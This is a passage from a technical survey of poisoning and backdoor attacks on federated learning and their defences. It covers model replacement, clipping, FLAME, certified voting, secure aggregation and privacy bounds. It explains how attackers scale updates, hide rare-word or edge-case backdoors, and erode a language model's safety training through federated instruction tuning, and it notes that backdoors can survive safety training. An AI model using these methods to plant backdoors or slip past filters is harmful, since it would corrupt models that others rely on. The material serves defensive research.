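Poisoned data alone is a slow way to plant a backdoor, since averaging dilutes one client's update and later rounds wear the effect away. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced a faster method, the model-replacement attack that the FederatedTrust proposal includes as a test. If client $a$ has weight $p_a$ and wants to install a backdoored model $w^*$, it divides the change it needs by $p_a$, and the averaging cancels the division:

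$$w_{t+1}=w_t+p_a\cdot\frac{w^*-w_t}{p_a}+\sum_{k\ne a}p_k\Delta_k=w^*+\sum_{k\ne a}p_k\Delta_k$$

Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel out, so the new shared model is very close to $w^*$. The attacker doesn't need to see anyone else's update. If it doesn't know its weight in the average, it can raise the scaling factor from round to round and test whether the backdoor works.

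Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. The backdoor made the model classify cars with a natural feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. One malicious client, selected once, raised the backdoor's success to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. The effect then faded, at a speed that varied between backdoors. In a next-word predictor trained on the posts of about 80,000 Reddit users, eight malicious users were enough for 50% success. (For poisoned data alone, the paper gives both 400 users and 2.5% of users, which would be about 2,000.)

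Model replacement can also undo a defence against evasion. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) found that a single client could replace an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one, which greatly reduced robustness while test accuracy stayed high. The paper notes that an attacker would not normally have a suitable ordinary model already, and examines how a few cooperating clients could extract one. Hospitals that use adversarial training should therefore also limit the size of updates.

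With a limit of $M$ on the length of every update, client $a$ can move the shared model by at most $p_aM$ in a round. Reaching $w^*$ then takes at least

$$\frac{\lVert w^*-w_t\rVert}{p_aM}$$

rounds, even if the honest clients never push back. Suppose ten hospitals have equal weights and $w^*$ lies at a distance of 0.5. Without a limit, the malicious hospital sends an update of length 5 and succeeds at once. With a limit of 1, it moves the model by at most 0.1 per round and needs at least five rounds. A phone with a weight of one thousandth would need 500, and the service may never select it again. The limit comes close to stopping a lone phone but only slows a hospital.

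### Clipping with added noise

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) combined this limit with noise. The server clips each update, averages the results and adds a little Gaussian noise to every parameter, which obscures small changes that remain after clipping. There is far too little noise to provide a meaningful privacy guarantee.

They tested it on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The backdoor made the model read 7s written by certain people as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of those 7s. One client in every round was malicious, which corresponds to 3.3% of all users being malicious. The attacker knew the limit and kept the malicious client's update small enough that multiplying it by 30 would just reach that limit.

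In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 largely stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on the main task, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. Combining the limit of 5 with added noise helped, again with little effect on the main task. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, while the figure gives it as the standard deviation. The two readings imply standard deviations that differ by a factor of about six, so it makes sense to try both when copying the setting. Sun and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the limit or the amount of noise.

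Text models are harder to protect. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the test on Reddit comments, where clipping left three backdoors with success rates of about 60 to 70%. Adding noise lowered two of these rates only to 57% and 55%. On a dataset of short messages labelled by sentiment, the backdoor success rate was 43% with clipping and 35% after adding noise.

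*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) reports that backdoors tied to rare words end up almost as successful with clipping as without it. One likely reason is that a language model has separate parameters for each word. A backdoor tied to a rare word needs to change only a few of them, so its update can be small, and honest clients who never use the word won't change them back.

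The same weakness exists outside text. Zhang and colleagues, who built the FLPoison benchmark, describe "edge-case" backdoors, which use inputs that rarely occur in ordinary data, such as digits from historical documents when the model classifies modern ones. Honest clients have no such examples, so their training does not correct the error. Another attack, Neurotoxin, makes a backdoor last by confining it to parameters that honest clients seldom update. Clipping limits how quickly a backdoor enters the model, but the backdoor's removal depends on whether honest clients' training happens to overwrite it.

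### FoolsGold

Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold for an attacker who runs many fake clients. The fakes all work towards the same wrong answer, so their updates should resemble each other more than honest ones do. The server adds up all the updates each client has sent so far, giving a history $H_i$, and starts from the weight

$$v_i=1-\max_{j\ne i}\cos(H_i,H_j)$$

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two clients' update histories, so fakes can't avoid detection by sending updates of different lengths. Suppose two fakes have a similarity of 0.95, while no honest client has a similarity above 0.2 to anyone. Subtracting each client's highest similarity from 1 gives the fakes a weight of 0.05 and the honest clients at least 0.8. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes them towards 0 or 1, which removes the fakes. A pardoning step reduces the penalty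 for an honest client that happens to resemble a fake.

FoolsGold needs no estimate of how many clients are malicious, and can work even if most are. Fung and colleagues tested it on four datasets and found that it defended against groups of fake clients better than earlier methods, including Multi-Krum. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) reports that it was much more resistant than plain averaging on CIFAR-10, but has problems with memory and scale when one server does all the computation. FoolsGold also requires the server to see every individual update, and at least one honest client to hold examples of each class.

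A lone attacker resembles no other client, so it keeps its full weight and defeats FoolsGold. The method may also reduce the weights of two honest hospitals that resemble each other because their patients are similar. It is therefore a poor choice for a group of ten hospitals with one compromised member. It suits a service that expects many fake accounts, provided that clients return often enough to build up a history.

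### FLAME and DeepSight

FLAME makes nearly the opposite assumption, that honest clients form a majority whose models point in similar directions. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, accept that no filter can catch every backdoor, so they combine three defences. In each round, the server:

1. measures the angle between every pair of clients' models;
2. looks for a dense group containing more than half the clients, which means at least six out of ten, and drops everyone outside it;
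3. clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates, including the dropped ones;
4. averages them with equal weights and adds Gaussian noise.

The grouping removes models that point in an unusual direction, and the clipping deals with scaled-up updates. Noise is meant to erase whatever backdoors remain. Its standard deviation depends on the median length $S$:

$$\sigma=\lambda S,\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

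Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the parameters of differential privacy. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a model would be almost the same with or without the poisoned examples, it can't contain the backdoor. They call the resulting model "backdoor-free", but their proof covers only linear models, and they rely on experiments for deep networks.

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the formula gives a $\lambda$ of about 4.8. The noise on each parameter would then typically be several times as large as the whole median update, which would ruin any large network. A usable model needs a far larger $\varepsilon$, which makes the guarantee correspondingly weak.

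FLAME's practical results are stronger than its theory. Nguyen and colleagues report that it removed backdoors with negligible loss of accuracy in image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection. It was also among the better defences against data attacks in FLPoison. However, it still drops an honest cancer centre whose model points in an unusual direction. *FTA* (2023) describes an attack with adaptable triggers that got past eight defences, including FLAME and norm clipping, mostly on image tasks.

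DeepSight (Rieger et al., 2022) tries not to drop clients merely for being unusual. It estimates what kind of data produced each update. A client that trains heavily on one target label changes the final-layer parameters for that label much more than those for other labels, and its model responds differently to random test inputs. The server groups clients with similar patterns, removes groups where many members seem to have trained on suspiciously uniform data, and clips the remaining updates. An unusual hospital with a varied mix of cases can therefore stay in the training.

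DeepSight can wrongly flag a clinic that sees almost only tumours, because its data is uniform, and an attacker can look normal by mixing a few poisoned scans into a large, varied collection. In FLPoison, DeepSight roughly halved the success of data attacks on MNIST but was by far the slowest defence.

### Repairing the finished model

The hospitals can also try to remove a backdoor after training, without having to work out who planted it. One method, pruning, deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, because backdoors often use them. Each hospital ranks the neurons by how active they are on its own data. The server combines the rankings and deletes the least active neurons until accuracy starts to fall.

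*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) combined pruning with correction of extreme parameter values. On Fashion-MNIST, this reduced attack success from 99.7% to 1.9% but lowered accuracy by 5.5%. Fine-tuning the pruned model reduced the accuracy drop to 1.7% and left attack success at 6.4%.

Pruning fails if the backdoor uses the same neurons as ordinary inputs, since deleting them would damage the classifier. Malicious clients also help rank the neurons and can report that the backdoor's neurons are important. Fine-tuning on clean data may do little to change the model's response to the trigger if none of the clean scans contains anything like it.

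### Certified defences

A certificate provides a proof about every attack of a stated kind, instead of experiments against known attacks. The two main approaches prove different things.

CRFL, from Xie and colleagues in 2021, applies randomised smoothing to the model's parameters instead of its inputs. In every round, the server clips the shared model and adds noise. After training, CRFL makes many noisy copies of the final model, which vote on each input. It uses the margin of the vote to calculate how large a change to the training data the prediction can withstand. Within that limit, the prediction is guaranteed to be the same as if the malicious clients had trained on clean data.

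That guarantee holds only while the trigger is small enough. The permitted size shrinks as the number of malicious clients, the number of poisoned examples or the scaling factor increases. The proof also assumes a simple kind of model and doesn't cover arbitrary updates from an intruder who ignores the training program. The experiments used logistic regression. For a deep network that classifies scans, CRFL is better understood as clipping with noise than as a certified defence, and FLPoison found that CRFL barely reduced the success of data attacks.

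FLCert, from Cao and colleagues in 2022, allows malicious clients to send anything at all. One version divides the clients into separate groups, trains an independent model in each and lets the models vote. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's model, so $m$ malicious clients can change at most $m$ votes. If the winning class has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, the answer is certain to stay the same when

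$$v_1-v_2>2m$$

The factor of 2 appears because each corrupted model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up.

For example, ten hospitals could form five pairs, each training one model. Suppose four models label a new scan "tumour" and one labels it "clear", a margin of 3. A malicious hospital can change only its own pair's vote, which shifts the margin by 2, so one such hospital could not reverse the answer but two in different pairs could. If the model that voted "clear" did so because a white square in the scan triggered a backdoor, the backdoor did not change the final answer.

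Now suppose the hospitals test 1,000 scans in a trial without an attack, and get these results:

| Models that gave the right answer | Scans | Malicious hospitals the right answer withstands |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 780 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 90 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 or fewer | 80 | Already wrong |

Ordinary accuracy is 92%, while certified accuracy is 87% against one malicious hospital and 78% against two. These figures apply only to the scans as tested. A scan with a white square added is a different input that needs its own vote, and the square might cause some honest models to misclassify it too. The certificate compares training with and without the attack, so it does not show whether the original answer was right.

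The main drawback is that each model learns from less data. In the example, each model learns from two hospitals instead of ten, and all five models must run on every scan. More groups would tolerate more attackers but leave less data for each model. Cao, Jia and Gong reported 88% certified accuracy on MNIST with 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, using an earlier version of the method that trained each model on a random sample of clients. Medical scans are much harder to classify than digits, and small groups with skewed data would probably lose more accuracy.

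FLCert's certificate depends on the number of malicious clients, not their share, which is a problem for large phone services. If 1,000 phones out of a million are malicious, FLCert needs at least 2,001 groups of about 500 phones each, and every model must agree on the prediction.

### Language models fine-tuned by a federation

Organisations can also use federated learning to adapt an existing large language model to their own data. They usually do this with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, so clients exchange only these matrices. In one setup, the model had 6.7 billion parameters and the matrices had about 17 million.

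*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) showed that malicious clients can use federated instruction tuning to erode a model's safety training. Honest clients train on ordinary questions with helpful answers, or on harmful requests with refusals. Malicious clients train on harmful requests with harmful answers, which they can take from public safety datasets or generate with another language model. The attack uses no secret trigger, but it resembles a backdoor because the model still answers normal questions well.

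The experiments fine-tuned Llama2-7B with ten clients, three of them malicious, and sampled three clients in each of 100 rounds. Afterwards the researchers gave the model harmful requests from a standard test set. They measured safety with a search for refusal phrases and with a language model trained to judge answers. The helpfulness score is out of ten. These results are for one of four pairings of honest and malicious datasets:

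| Training and defence | Safe by phrase search | Safe by model judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.9% | 66.2% | 4.19 |
| Attack, plain average | 49.8% | 26.0% | 4.14 |
| Attack, median | 48.7% | 23.9% | 3.88 |
| Attack, Krum | 55.4% | 27.9% | 4.16 |
| Attack, DnC | 56.0% | 25.4% | 4.00 |
| Attack, FoolsGold | 46.9% | 25.0% | 3.95 |
| Repair with existing data | 68.7% | 44.2% | 4.11 |
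| Repair with data from another model | 77.3% | 84.2% | 4.23 |
| Repair with the model's own data | 62.7% | 72.9% | 3.73 |

The older defences barely helped. Phrase search made the largest gain in any pairing, 15 points, which is more than the 4-point maximum stated in the abstract. Even with that gain, the model was safe only 46% of the time, compared with 79% without an attack.

Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients both teach the model to answer in detail without refusing. They differ in which requests they teach it to answer, but this hardly affects the direction of the update. When the researchers compared the updates of ten clients with five different datasets, the malicious updates formed no visible group, and Krum gave two honest clients a weight of zero.

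One defence repairs the combined model after the last round of training, without examining the updates. The server fine-tunes the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and normal questions with helpful answers. The examples can come from an existing dataset, another language model or the damaged model itself. Data from another model worked best, raising the judge's safety score to between 82% and 88% whichever aggregation rule the server had used during training.

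That is a large improvement for little computation, and any federation that fine-tunes a language model should probably include such a step. But the tests used plain harmful requests. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a backdoor in a language model can persist through safety training, so a repaired model could refuse every test request and still respond to a secret trigger.

#### Filters built for language models

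Two systems from 2026 again use filtering, with signals designed for LoRA updates. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple classifier in advance on examples of honest and malicious updates. During federated training, the server uses the classifier to decide how much weight to give each client. With three malicious clients out of ten and without a defence, Llama3.1-8B was safe only 15% of the time, according to a judge model. FoolsGold and FLAME raised this to 18%, and the best version of Safe-FedLLM raised it to 77%, about the same as without an attack.

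The approach depends on knowing what an attack looks like. Tao and colleagues trained their classifier on the same kinds of malicious data they later used in the attack, although they excluded overlapping examples. They acknowledge that the classifier may not transfer to another base model, and that clients must start from the same random values as the classifier's training examples did. The best version requires each client to train a second set of matrices only for inspection. A malicious client could presumably train that set on harmless data and poison only the real one.

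Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, revive the idea behind FoolsGold. They observe that malicious updates agree with one another more than honest ones do, and use this as follows:

1. The server links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8.
2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it connects other clients, and how close it is to the rest of the network.
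3. It looks for a majority group with similar numbers and drops everyone else.

In tests with ten clients, up to four of them malicious, FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious clients and wrongly rejected 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME caught about 19% of malicious clients (the paper reports 16%, but its figures for the five attacks average 19%) and rejected half the honest ones. Rejecting honest clients can strengthen a backdoor by removing the updates that counteract it. Adding strong noise blocked every backdoor in a similar test, but the model then produced gibberish.

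According to the abstract, FedGraph consistently brought attack success below 10%, but the results include several higher figures, such as 21% for one attack on LLaMA. Success rates of 29 to 50% in a sentiment test are less worrying, because they were about as high without the trigger. The models' quality is a more serious concern. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and random guessing gives a value equal to the size of the model's vocabulary. With plain averaging, perplexity was about 256,000, worse than random guessing for any of the three models tested. FedGraph's 353 is much better but still very poor for a modern language model, so these experiments are weak evidence that the defence preserves usefulness. A single malicious hospital would also have no partners to agree with, so the signal might disappear.

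#### Poisoned data at honest clients

Any filter that rejects clients relies on the poison coming from only a few of them. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider the case where every client may have poisoned examples, because honest organisations can collect them unknowingly, for instance from users' conversations or third-party datasets. The backdoor began to work when about 2% of each client's examples were poisoned, and worked well at about 10%.

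Removing clients makes no sense in this case, so Zhao and colleagues' method, ProtegoFed, removes individual examples. Each client calculates the gradient that each example would produce, converts it into a pattern of frequencies and groups similar patterns. Poisoned examples tend to stand out because they all push the model towards the same output. A client with little data may group its examples badly. In one test, an existing detector that each client ran alone found only 47 to 79% of the poisoned examples. ProtegoFed's clients therefore send the centres of their groups to the server, which compares the centres from all clients without seeing the examples. ProtegoFed found 92 to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced attack success to almost zero.

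*FedDetox* (2026) applies a similar idea to toxic text that clients hold unknowingly. It cleans the data on the client's phone, where the usual safety classifiers are too large to run. Both methods need the client's cooperation, and a malicious hospital would skip the cleaning. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tested ProtegoFed with a filter on updates, and report that the combination can handle poisoned data and malicious clients at the same time.

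## Combining defences with each other and with privacy protection

Adversarial training does not stop poisoning, and filtering updates does not stop evasion, so a federation that must withstand all three attacks needs several defences at once. Some defences work better together than alone, while others interfere with each other. Privacy protection interferes most, because it hides or blurs the updates that the server needs to inspect.

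### Adversarial training with an aggregation rule

In their 2020 study, Zizzo and colleagues also combined adversarial training with three aggregation rules in a federation of 51 clients. They tested each rule against the largest number of malicious clients it is designed to tolerate. Against the trimmed mean and Bulyan, these clients sent values 1 to 1.5 standard deviations below the mean of the honest clients' values, close enough to be mistaken for honest ones.

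| Rule | Malicious clients | MNIST: clean accuracy | MNIST: robust accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: clean accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 99.1% | 90.9% | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 99.0% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 69.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 94.0% | 46.2% | 70.0% | 50.5% |
| Bulyan | 0 | 99.1% | 92.7% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Bulyan | 12 | 96.6% | 79.0% | 78.1% | 60.1% |
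| Krum | 0 | 97.4% | 81.8% | 85.5% | 70.0% |
| Krum | 24 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 77.3% | 4.2% |

With no attack, combining the defences reduced accuracy only slightly, except with Krum on MNIST. Under attack, the trimmed mean on MNIST lost 5 points of clean accuracy and 47 points of robust accuracy. An operator who monitored only clean accuracy would see a small drop and miss the loss of half the protection against evasion. Bulyan did best, though it was tested against half as many attackers.

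The attack on Krum relied on Krum adopting one client's update whole. The attacker trained a model whose gradients almost vanish, and changed only one small layer so that the update stayed close to the honest ones. Robust accuracy on MNIST was 82% under standard PGD, but 0.3% once the researchers rescaled the model's output scores to restore the gradients. This deliberate gradient masking failed against the trimmed mean and Bulyan because averaging blurred the precise changes it needs.

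In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) check for such updates using abstract interpretation, which calculates limits on a model's output over a whole region of inputs instead of following gradients. They report that the check preserved robustness even against an adaptive attacker when every client selected for a round could be malicious.

Adversarial training can also make filtering harder by increasing the differences between honest clients, as Zhu and colleagues observed. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* traces this increase to the network's last layer. DeepSight inspects that layer for signs of unusual data, so it could wrongly flag honest clients more often.

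Larger differences also raise the error that no aggregation rule can avoid. *FedSurrogate* (2026) warns that robust aggregation's guarantees fail when variation among honest clients resembles an attack. The table's rows without malicious clients show little sign of this, but the clients in those rows held equal parts of a standard dataset, which is an easier test than skewed hospital data would be.

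### Filtering first, then repairing

Two backdoor defences are most useful together when they fail against different attacks, because two defences of the same kind miss the same attacks. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts backdoors by how far the malicious updates lie from the honest ones. Filters and size limits work against backdoors with large deviations, while fine-tuning the combined model on clean data removes those with small deviations.

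The test used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. The attacker knew the aggregation rule and saw every honest update before sending its own. The server held 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than the average client held. A defence counted as broken when attack success passed 50%.

| First defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Needed after adding fine-tuning | Attack success against the combination | Accuracy |
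|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 68% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79.1% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% | 79.6% |

Median of means averages random groups of updates and takes the median of the results. Multi-Metrics scores each client's model by three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%. Fine-tuning alone failed against a single malicious client. The three strongest combinations also resisted attack on skewed data, with attack success between 13% and 38%.

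This is good evidence for pairing a filter with repair, but Fenaux and colleagues are generous in calling these combinations "undefeated". A classifier that missed a third of the tumours marked with a white square would be unacceptable. Accuracy was also several points lower than the 83% or more that an undefended model achieved.

The researchers optimised the attacks against the first defence only. They argue that these attacks are also the best against the combination, because success depends only on how far the malicious updates are from honest ones. That may not hold for a backdoor tied to rare inputs, which can persist without a large deviation.

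Fine-tuning could also undo adversarial training if the server uses only ordinary images. A federation that wants both defences should probably include adversarial examples in the fine-tuning data.

### Secure aggregation hides what filters need

A server that sees single updates can sometimes reconstruct a client's data from them. Secure aggregation prevents this with random numbers that cancel out. Suppose three hospitals want to add up +0.02, +0.01 and −0.04. The first and second agree on the number 5, the first and third on 3, and the second and third on 2. In each pair, one hospital adds the number and the other subtracts it:

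$$(0.02+5+3)+(0.01-5+2)+(-0.04-3-2)=-0.01$$

The server receives 8.02, −2.99 and −5.04, which tell it almost nothing individually but have the correct sum. (Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that the masked values look completely random.)

The server can't work out a median, a Krum score or an angle from the sum of the clients' updates. It can ask clients to clip their own updates, but a malicious client would ignore the request. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) notes that cryptography handles averaging efficiently, but not medians or nearest neighbours.

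One way out is for each client to prove that its hidden update is small enough. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, do this as follows:

1. The client masks its update and sends a commitment, which fixes the values without revealing them.
2. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update's length is below the limit. The proof reveals nothing else about the update.
3. The server checks the proofs, discards any update that fails and adds up the rest.

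The limit on an update's length is 1.5 times the median length that clients report, so it shrinks as training converges. False reports can't move the median far as long as most clients are honest. The server learns the sum of the updates and the reported lengths, and that each accepted update is within the limit. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), the time to make and check a proof that an update is within the limit grows in proportion to the number of parameters, but the proof's size grows only with the logarithm of that number.

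A proof that an update is within a size limit doesn't show that the update is harmless. Lycklama and colleagues placed one malicious client among 30 or 40 clients in every round. With the size limit in place, backdoors on common inputs stayed below 10% success, but backdoors on rare inputs reached 50% after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. The attack became much more successful when common images were made rare by adding a pixel pattern of the same kind as the white square on tumour scans.

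*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a wider choice of checks. Each client splits its update into secret shares and distributes them among the other clients, who check the update together without seeing it. The server removes updates that fail and carries on with the round. The check can be any public test of a single update, such as a limit on its length or on its angle to a reference update, but it can't compare clients' updates with each other, as Krum does. With 100 clients, 10% of them sending poisoned updates, a round of MNIST training took 2.4 seconds.

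EIFFeL reveals the sum and whether each update passed. Its privacy also depends on how many clients collude. If the system is set up for $m$ malicious clients, any $m+1$ shares are enough to rebuild an update. If ten hospitals plan for one malicious member, two colluding members could therefore read a third's update. If they plan for two, it would take three colluding members, but the error correction can't handle more than two hospitals lying among the nine that check an update.

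ELSA splits trust between two servers instead. Lycklama and colleagues acknowledge that using several servers makes such checks more efficient, but think it is hard in practice to find servers that can be trusted not to collude.

Aggregating in small groups needs less cryptography. A server could divide 1,000 phones into 50 groups of 20, see only each group's average, and take the median of the 50 averages. Ten malicious phones would spoil at most ten groups, which the median can tolerate. But each phone's update would be hidden among 20 instead of 1,000. Ten hospitals grouped in pairs would get almost no privacy, since a server that colluded with one member of a pair could subtract that member's update from the pair's total and read the other's.

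Trusted hardware avoids the restriction on aggregation rules. The clients send encrypted updates to a protected area of the server's processor, which decrypts them, can run any aggregation rule, including DnC or FLAME, and releases only the result. The hospitals then have to trust the processor's manufacturer and the code that runs in the protected area. Attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory use.

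### Privacy, robustness and accuracy

Secure aggregation doesn't stop the finished model from revealing its training data. Differential privacy limits this leak with noise, and the effect on robustness depends on who adds it. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, cite earlier results showing that privacy and robustness can help each other if the server is trusted with exact data. If it isn't, each client has to add noise before sending its update. They proved that the training error is then at least of the order of

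$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2nN^2}+\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2N^2}+\frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. There are $n$ clients with $N$ examples each, $f$ of the clients are malicious, the model has $d$ parameters, and $G^2$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the last is the cost of malicious clients alone. The middle term is the extra cost of protecting against both.

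Halving epsilon quadruples the first two terms, while doubling each client's data divides them by four. Adding clients reduces the first term, but it reduces the second only if the share of malicious clients also falls.

The middle term is $f/d$ times the first. For one malicious hospital and a million parameters, that ratio is one millionth, so privacy protection accounts for nearly all of the damage. This holds only with a suitable aggregation rule. For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, the best guarantee multiplies the middle term by $d$, making it $f$ times the first.

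SMEA, the rule that achieves the bound, tries every group of $n-f$ clients and averages the group whose updates vary least in their most variable direction. This is manageable for ten hospitals with one malicious member, which have ten such groups, but impractical for a round of 1,000 phones with ten malicious ones, which has about $2.6\times10^{23}$.

For ten hospitals with 1,000 scans each, the proof of the bound requires an epsilon below about 0.02, which is far stricter than most systems use, although a weaker version of the bound avoids this condition. The proof also covers only estimating an average. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) defends this choice by arguing that many training methods reduce to this problem under standard assumptions, but those assumptions often fail for deep networks.

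#### What the noise does to a filter

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, give the standard deviation of the noise that each client must add to every parameter:

$$\sigma=\frac{2C\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}}{N\varepsilon}$$

where $C$ is the largest gradient length for one example and $T$ is the number of training steps. With $C=1$, 100 steps, 1,000 scans, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and a fairly loose epsilon of 10, $\sigma$ is about 0.0096. That looks small, but over a million parameters the noise has a length of 9.6, while an honest gradient has a length of at most 1. Averaging ten hospitals still leaves noise of length 3.

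Krum fails badly here. Two honest updates carry separate noise, so they lie about 13.6 apart. A malicious client can leave out the noise and place its update in the middle, only 9.6 from each honest one, which gets it the best score. The client could move its update almost 9.6 from the middle, nearly ten times the length of the longest honest gradient, and still get the best score.

Boudou and colleagues studied the gap between a model's error on training data and its error on new data. In theory and in tests with seven clients, one of them malicious, adding a little noise for privacy widened the gap and adding a lot narrowed it. Practical privacy settings usually fall in the range where noise widens the gap. A narrower gap does not necessarily mean a better model, since a model that has learned almost nothing does equally badly on both kinds of data.

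Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan proposed CafCor in 2025 to reduce the noise without trusting the server. Each pair of clients shares a secret random seed and uses it to add opposite noise that cancels in the sum, much like the masks in secure aggregation. Each client also adds a smaller amount of independent noise, which remains. The researchers prove that accuracy comes close to that achieved with a trusted server when few clients are malicious, and support this with tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A malicious client can reveal its own seeds to the server, but not those that honest clients share with each other. But if the aggregation rule drops a client, the noise that client shared with the others no longer cancels.

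### Settings to check in a framework

Software that includes a defence may still use plain averaging until someone turns the defence on. Before training with Flower, NVIDIA FLARE or FederatedScope, an operator should check and record four settings in the installed version: the aggregation rule, the limit on update length, whether the server can access individual updates, and who adds noise. *ByzFL* (2025), a research framework, is useful for trying out a combination first because it lets users put nearest-neighbour mixing before Multi-Krum and simulate attacks on the result.

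### Two complete configurations

These configurations are starting points, and nobody has tested either one as a whole. The first assumes that one hospital in ten is compromised, and the second that an attacker controls 0.1% of a million phones.

| | Ten hospitals | A million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per round | All 10 | 1,000, chosen at random |
| Aggregation rule | Nearest-neighbour mixing, then Multi-Krum averaging nine updates, with equal weights | Plain average with equal weights, under secure aggregation |
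| Client training | Adversarial training with ten PGD steps and a correction for skewed labels | Ordinary training, with a cap on examples per phone |
| Clipping limit | 1.5 times the median length in the round | 1.5 times the median reported length, with a RoFL proof |
| Privacy setting | Aggregation in trusted hardware, no added noise | Server adds noise to the sum, epsilon about 1.4 per phone |
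| After training | Fine-tuning on clean and adversarial public scans | None |
| Main attack left uncovered | A slow backdoor on rare inputs | Evasion |

The hospitals use Multi-Krum because Krum would let one member replace the whole model with one that only appears robust. Mixing reduces the differences that skewed data and adversarial training create. They should introduce the adversarial examples gradually.

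Without the noise, the hospitals have no formal privacy guarantee, so they should keep the model among themselves. If they plan to publish it, they could start from a public network and train only a final layer of 1,000 parameters. With the same settings as before, the noise in the average would then have a length of about 0.1 instead of 3. But they would lose most of the benefit of adversarial training, unless the public network was already robust.

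The compromised hospital can still build up the white-square backdoor by poisoning a few scans in every round, and the final fine-tuning might not remove it.

For the phones, clipping improves both robustness and privacy. If the clipping limit is $M$, one phone can move the average by at most $M/1{,}000$ in a round. The server adds noise with a standard deviation of $M$ to each parameter of the sum, or $M/1{,}000$ after averaging, so the noise in any single direction is typically about as large as the biggest change one phone can make. Over 1,000 rounds, a standard calculation gives an epsilon of about 1.4 with $\delta=10^{-7}$, if the selection of phones is random and secret. This noise will reduce accuracy in a large model. Selecting more phones per round would reduce the noise in the average but raise epsilon.

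This setting requires trusting the server to add the noise, because it has access to the exact sum first. It also assumes that device checks keep out fake phones.

Evasion remains an unsolved problem because, as *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) points out, lightweight clients lack the resources for adversarial training. FedRBN would let more powerful phones do this training for the others, but its server compares statistics from individual clients, and secure aggregation would hide those statistics.

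## Testing whether the defended model resists attack

Defences that work separately may fail together, so an operator has to test the complete system. The safest place is a separate copy of the federation, where the operator's own staff play the malicious clients. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train an undefended model with plain FedAvg on the same data, and run every attack on it. An attack that does no harm here can't show whether a defence works.
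2. Run standard attacks on the defended model. FLPoison, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, supplies 15 for poisoning, and AutoAttack covers evasion.
3. Run adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence.
4. Repeat each test with new random starting parameters and different malicious clients. Five runs without a failure are weak evidence, because a defence that fails 45% of the time would still pass all five about one time in twenty.
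5. Report results for each client as well as the average.
6. Test again after each retraining.

The operator should write down the pass marks before the first test, since it is tempting to adjust them afterwards.

### Six pitfalls in published tests

Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and found six pitfalls in how researchers had tested them:

| Pitfall | How common | Remedy |
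|---|---|---|
| Intrinsically robust datasets | About 30% tested only on MNIST | Use tasks of varying difficulty, including text |
| Homogeneous client data | About 50% used IID data | Use real federated datasets, or split ordinary ones unevenly |
| Slow-converging algorithms | About 40% used FedSGD | Use a fast algorithm such as FedAvg |
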